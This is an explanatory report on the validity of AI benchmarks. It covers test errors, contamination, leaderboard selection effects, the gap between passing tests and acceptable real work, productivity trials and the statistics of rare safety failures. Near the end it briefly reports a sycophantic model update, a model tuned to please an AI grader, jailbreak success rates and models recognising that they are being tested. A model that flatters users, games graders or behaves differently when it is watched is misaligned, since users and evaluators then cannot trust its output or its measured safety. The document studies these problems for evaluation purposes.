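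Part of the rise came from correcting errors in the test. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch then corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to count as wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only about 62% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then correspond to about 60% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

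Scores have also risen on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model had tools, which may account for some of the gain.

### How researchers build benchmarks

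*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), is the largest review of how well benchmarks support the claims people base on them. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened them down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

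For each paper, the experts answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses only items that were readily available | 12.3% |
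| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. These percentages are approximate because coding the papers took judgement. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two coders would agree about 76% of the time.

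Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability precisely
- keep other abilities from affecting the score
- choose a representative set of tasks
- report the limits of any reused material
- prepare for contamination
- compare models statistically
- analyse the errors
- explain why the score supports the claim

A representative question set is hard to assemble. Many benchmarks borrow questions from human exams, and exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. When a benchmark requires a strict answer format, a model can also lose points for formatting even though its mathematics is right.

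In the review, Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, as a worked example. They consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

The review measures how carefully researchers build and report benchmarks, not whether the scores predict anything. A carelessly built benchmark might still rank models correctly, as *Win at Chess* did for weak programs. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

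### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of the items and can solve a fraction p of the rest. Its score is

s = c + (1 − c)p

A model that can really solve 40% of the questions will score 52% if it has memorised a fifth of them.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on items its developer may have seen with its scores on items the developer has not seen, much as Kopec, Newborn and Yu compared old and new chess positions. FrontierMath allows this comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, has access to only part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of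 the others.

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is the opposite of what contamination would cause. But the check is too weak to rule out a sizeable effect. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were held out, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. OpenAI also had the text of every problem in those tiers, including the ones whose solutions it lacked.

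Fresh questions offer better protection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen older flaws in training, so it built another version using flaws from June to August 2026.

### Training on similar questions

A developer can also raise a score by training on items similar to those in the test, without using the test items themselves. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to Elo.

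Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, where an AI judge compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from the Arena | ArenaHard wins | MMLU score |
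|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard result more than doubled, while the MMLU score did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a poor check because a model can get better at answering people's requests without learning more facts. A better check would have people judge the three copies' answers to requests from outside the Arena.

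LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment did not measure Arena ratings, because it used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena ratings, but that correlation comes from comparing different models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

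### Publishing the best of many attempts

A third way to get a higher score is to test many versions of a model and release the one that does best. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The Arena published scores only for models that developers released.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high, because it belongs to the luckiest version. If luck shifts each rating by a typical amount σ, the highest of N ratings will on average be too high by

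- 0.56σ for 2 versions
- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- 2.0σ for 27 versions
- 2.25σ for 50 versions

To see the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer with many entries can take advantage of the noise. The margins imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

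LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave gains of 50 to 100 points. As LMArena notes, those figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose.

New votes correct for luck, just as Fishtest's second test does for chess patches. They don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena voters really prefer. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they received ratings of 1059 and 1097. LMArena considers such selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it finds the best model depends on how well the votes reflect what other users need.

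The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the first reply from LMArena's operators did not address developers' freedom to hide their lower scores. Those scores would help outsiders judge how reliably a company builds good models. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

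### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Contamination and narrow training usually affect some benchmarks more than others, so combining many of them should give a better estimate of ability. Psychologists do this for people with a *latent factor model*:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities. L gives the *loadings*, or how strongly each score depends on each ability. The term e contains whatever is specific to a single benchmark, including memorised answers. If two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on one shared ability and nothing else in common, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

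Kearns applied this method to 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variation they shared. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

Kearns suspected that the factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, so the *structured capabilities model* includes size explicitly. In simplified form, with one ability, it has two equations:

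f = w log n + ε

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(f − b)])

In the first equation, ability depends on n, the number of parameters, and ε allows for models that are better or worse than their size suggests. The second equation converts ability into a score. The constant c is the score from guessing, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On a task with four choices, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

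To test the structured model's predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the language models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of language models on the missing task to estimate how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for an existing method that also uses the other scores, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

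The structured model's lead over the existing method is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Both methods' advantage over model size alone is much clearer and holds on all 19 tasks. Scores on familiar tasks therefore contain a lot of information about how a language model will do on an unfamiliar one.

It is less clear that size explains the dominant factor. The largest factor falls to 41% of the shared variation in the structured model, which Kearns takes as evidence that the general ability was an illusion. But it falls to the same 41% in a version that leaves out size and keeps only the curved relationship between ability and score. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48.

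A strong common factor is good news for benchmarks, whatever causes it. If k tasks have an average correlation of r, the correlation between their average score and the shared ability is

√[kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

With r at 0.64, this gives 0.80 for one task and 0.95 for five. A few imperfect tests can therefore rank models well if the tests' faults are independent. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, so their scores may correlate partly because they all measure skill at multiple-choice tests.

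The factor also describes differences between models, and is little help in predicting what happens when a developer trains one model to do better on a particular benchmark. That training may raise e and leave f unchanged. In chess, search depth corresponds to the common factor, and tuning an engine on a test suite can raise its score without making it search deeper.

A single overall score can also hide differences that matter to users. On an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Barry and Lee, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

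### Why mathematics tests predicted well

Recent results in mathematics are evidence against the view that benchmark scores are mostly an illusion. In the year after GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, AI models began to settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several cases from before GPT-6 Astra's release. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

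On 6 October, after models had saturated Tier 4, OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Memorised answers cannot explain these results, because the problems had no known solutions.

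However, a list of successes does not give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". To measure the rate, they selected 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, and gave five models one attempt at each. A model could spend up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, and had to produce a proof that Lean accepted.

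GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release.

The same model scored about 98% on one test of research mathematics and 3% on another. The first score was good evidence that the model could do original mathematics, but it didn't measure how much. The model with the best mathematics scores was also the only one of the five to solve any of the problems, though chance alone would produce that match one time in five. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems despite its part in the Jacobian counterexample, so the choice of problem and the human guidance probably matter a lot.

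One reason the tests predicted as well as they did is that answers in mathematics can be checked. This changes the cost of failure. If a model has a chance p of proving a theorem in one attempt, its chance of at least one proof in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-6 Astra proved an Erdős conjecture in one of three attempts. If each attempt has a 1/3 chance of success, ten independent attempts will produce at least one proof 98% of the time. The failed attempts cost money but do no other harm, because the proof checker Lean rejects them. A chess engine can't take back a bad move, so the result of a game depends heavily on how rarely it blunders. Benchmarks and test suites mainly measure how often a model or engine succeeds, which is much closer to what matters in proving theorems than in playing chess.

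The other reason is that the test resembles the work. With both a FrontierMath problem and an open conjecture, the model starts from a precise statement and has to work out something new. The match is imperfect because a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument, while a proof has to be complete. Programs can also check code automatically, but a real software project requires more than passing a benchmark's tests.

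Even within mathematics, general benchmarks can miss large differences. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten problems in October and had thirty experts grade the solutions. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, although Epoch had measured downloadable models as only about four months behind on general benchmarks. The gap is too large to attribute to luck, even though this was only one system on ten problems.

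The graders also looked at things Lean does not check, such as citations, which they found adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

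## Measuring whole tasks and real work

A software developer's work is harder to score than a chess engine's, which can be measured by counting wins. The closest equivalent to a game result is software that people use and that keeps working, but this takes months to observe and depends on many people besides the developer. Researchers therefore usually measure something earlier, by running automatic tests on the code, asking an expert whether it is good enough, timing how long a whole job takes, or counting what companies release and customers use. The measures later in this list are closer to the outcome and generally cost more.

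Most of the evidence concerns software, because developers keep detailed records. On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, a contributor proposes a change as a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* review it, then merge it into the project, ask for changes or reject it.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, writes a fix for each issue. The fix counts as correct if it passes automatic tests based on the original human fix.

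In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how many of these fixes a project would accept. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them. The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

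After this correction, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues but wrote an acceptable fix for only about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on 47 fixes, which gives the 68% a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's error estimates omit this uncertainty. Within that margin, the corrected acceptance rate could be from 28% to 41%, still well below 58%.

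Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes. On many of the issues where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote fixes that passed but were badly written.

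METR also used both measures to estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon from tests | Time horizon from maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
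| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the reviews by maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic models. The exact time horizons are unreliable because most tasks are similar in length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate them.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use.

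An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50% for passing attempts, so this result is not necessarily worse than the later one.

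All four attempts that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting errors. These faults were about as common in attempts that failed, so passing was little guide to how well the rest of the job was done. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. A rejected fix can still be useful, just as a chess move that gets no points on a test suite may be nearly as good as the best one.

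Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check a particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. METR found this problem on only one of 27 issues where maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, though the sample wasn't random.

Some newer benchmarks try to include the maintainers' standards. The AI company Cognition built one with more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 13.4%, on its hardest part. Hard tasks and strict standards both lower that figure, so it can't be compared directly with METR's.

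### Does AI save developers time?

Even an acceptable fix may not save time if instructing and correcting the model takes a developer longer than writing the code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* with 246 tasks and 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

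Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers then estimated the change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Choosing the tasks before the coin flip stops AI from inflating the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The trial covered experts working on large projects with strict standards, so AI might have helped beginners, or experts working on unfamiliar code.

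METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for this reason. Pay was also lower than in the first trial, at $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably discouraged people too.

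Even a randomised trial on real work can use an unrepresentative set of tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves a sixth of the developer's time. But if the developer leaves the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

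### Pull requests, releases and downloads

Researchers who use company records don't have to get people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two stricter methods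 gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time, but acknowledge that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

The company had made pull requests a target, so Goodhart's law is an obvious worry. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they apparently didn't, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The increase also followed each developer's own adoption of AI, with little change when the company announced the target. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues say none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

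Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring about serious faults. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing it, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

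In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

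| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step towards a finished product. Part of the drop at the last step, software releases, comes from how the effect was defined. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Commits still rose by 140% when those agents were excluded.

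Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from the earlier stages and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code C and human effort H, this corresponds to

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

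When code (C) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The real process has several stages, but the same limit applies at each.

Demirer and colleagues also counted apps in four online marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out most software that businesses buy or write for themselves, including the kind made by the company that He and colleagues studied.

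These studies measure different outcomes, so they don't contradict one another. Becker and colleagues timed jobs that developers had chosen in advance, He and colleagues counted changes, and Demirer and colleagues counted products and their use. A team that merges twice as many changes may put them all into an existing product, with no additional releases. The measures can differ widely. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarizes an argument by Thomas Kwa, who inferred under standard economic assumptions that coding agents made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

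Another approach is to estimate how long accepted work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had three AI models do this for 7,524 pull requests merged into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By the models' rough estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

### Jobs that people pay for

Paid work in any profession can be judged by whether the client would accept it. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the original freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

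OpenAI's GDPval, published a month earlier, gave a very different impression. It covers 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

The two tests sample different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and most require a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects took people longer on average and often required video, audio or 3D models, where one broken file can ruin the job. A percentage score on "real work" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the work.

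Those scores are about a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

### Medical answers and medical help

A model can also do its part well while the person using it benefits little. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and other colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

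When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and some did not follow good suggestions. Tests in which another language model played the patient did not predict these failures.

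The 94.9% is better evidence of the models' medical knowledge, because this trial tested how well the public could use them. But a company that offers medical advice to the public is claiming that its users will be better off, and a test of that claim has to include users' mistakes. A chess match doesn't need to account for such mistakes because the engine plays its own moves.

The trial also has limits, because its participants were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about real symptoms, and its models, including GPT-4o, are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, but a test with complete written cases would not show that.

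### Work without a checkable answer

It can take years to learn whether a research idea was any good, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' opinions instead. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

At first, researchers agreed with colleagues who had not taken part in the same discussion only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers first discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences. It rose to 77% when they kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Compilers of chess suites similarly dropped positions with several good moves. Like those suites, the benchmark leaves out close decisions, which researchers often have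 to make.

In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model scored higher, 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than guessing would normally give. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question.

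In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A model that is good at carrying out tasks may therefore not be good at judging which research is worth doing. The evidence is thin, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If the labels and a typical researcher are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, their 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87%.

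Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Training is one plausible reason for such a gap, since developers can reward a model automatically when a program can check its answer. The puzzle-trained chess network also improved at what its training rewarded.

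There is good evidence for a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. In METR's study, the models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Open-ended skills may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point, as METR suggested in 2025.

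### Asking users which answer they prefer

Asking people to choose between two answers is an easy way to judge open-ended work, and Chatbot Arena has collected a very large number of votes this way. The requests come from real users, so they include tasks that no benchmark designer thought of. But a voter usually decides within minutes, before finding out whether the advice works or the code has a hidden bug.

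In 2024 the Arena's operators found that voters also favored longer answers and heavier formatting, and they began publishing ratings that correct for this. In simplified form, the correction treats an appealing style as extra points in the Elo formula, estimates from many votes how many points it is worth, and removes them from the ratings. If two models are otherwise equal, a style advantage worth 50 points will win one of them 57% of the votes. The correction can also remove some real quality, because a clear layout can make an answer more useful.

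Flattery is harder to remove than length. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model was too agreeable. Users in a small trial had seemed to like it, and OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily help. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will like but bad at working out what a user wants. Most of the user feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative, though the sample wasn't representative.

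### The price of precision

Measuring real work costs far more than playing chess games. The first developer trial had 246 tasks, which at two hours each and $150 an hour come to about $74,000 in pay. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Narrowing that to about 5% either way would take around ten times as many tasks and about $740,000. Stockfish's developers can detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points in match score with about 9,500 games, which take a single processor core 79 hours. A sequential test like theirs could reduce the number of tasks in a trial, but each task would still take a person two hours.

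The results also go out of date quickly. When METR published its maintainers' verdicts in March 2026, the newest model in the study was already about six months old. A chess programmer can rerun an old match with a new engine, but testing a new model requires new reviews from maintainers, who may judge differently if they have already seen the issue. METR found no sign of this in its study.

Cheaper methods, such as surveys and company records, have their own problems. METR (2026) regards surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities. The developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Company records are plentiful, but people choose when to use AI and for what, which can bias comparisons between work done with and without it.

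But many decisions don't need the precision of a chess test. Stockfish's developers look for gains of one or two Elo points because their engine is already extremely strong and they accept many small improvements. A company deciding whether it can merge AI-written code without review needs to know only whether most of the code is acceptable. Four reviewers were enough for METR to find a gap of 24 points between test results and maintainers' judgments, which is about nine times its standard error.

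## Safety evaluations and rare failures

Safety evaluations often test for failures that occur once in thousands or millions of uses, which are harder to find than a gap of 24 percentage points. A single failure may matter more than everything the model does well. Chess is a better comparison here than mathematics, because an engine can play 39 good moves and lose the game with the fortieth.

For the same reason, a model's average score can improve while the model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, and one severe error does as much harm as 1,000 minor ones.

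| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 5% of uses | 2% of uses |
| Severe errors | 1 in 100,000 uses | 1 in 5,000 uses |
| Likely score on a 1,000-item test | about 95% | about 98% |
| Harm per 1,000 uses, counted in minor errors | 60 | 220 |

The new version scores better but does more than three times as much harm as the old one. It has an 82% chance of completing the 1,000 items without a severe error, so the test probably won't detect the increase. A chess suite that scores every wrong move as zero similarly fails to distinguish blunders from smaller mistakes, but a chess programmer can find the blunders by having the engine play games.

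Safety testers usually can't run a model until the frequency of its failures is clear, because some of those failures would be disasters. The harms also differ enormously in size, from a nonsense entry in a web form to deaths, so a count of failures is less informative than a count of lost chess games. A language model may also work out that somebody is testing it.

### What a clean test rules out

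As with blunders in a chess game, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The highest failure rate that a clean result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.3%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is a long task that costs $50 to run, the total is about $150 million.

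The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the tester has only 20 independent trials, and the limit is 14%.

Some failures involve an attacker who can keep trying. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, reports that the measured success of jailbreaks depends on how many attempts the tester allows and who judges the answers. A model that resists 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Easy retries help an attacker for the same reason they help an AI system prove theorems. The survey found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently to the leading models, so the rates they publish are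 often not comparable.

### Models that recognise a test

A chess engine can at most recognise particular positions, as Rebel apparently did, but a language model can infer from a task's wording or implausible setting that it is probably being tested, even if it has never seen the item. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It matters most in tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend.

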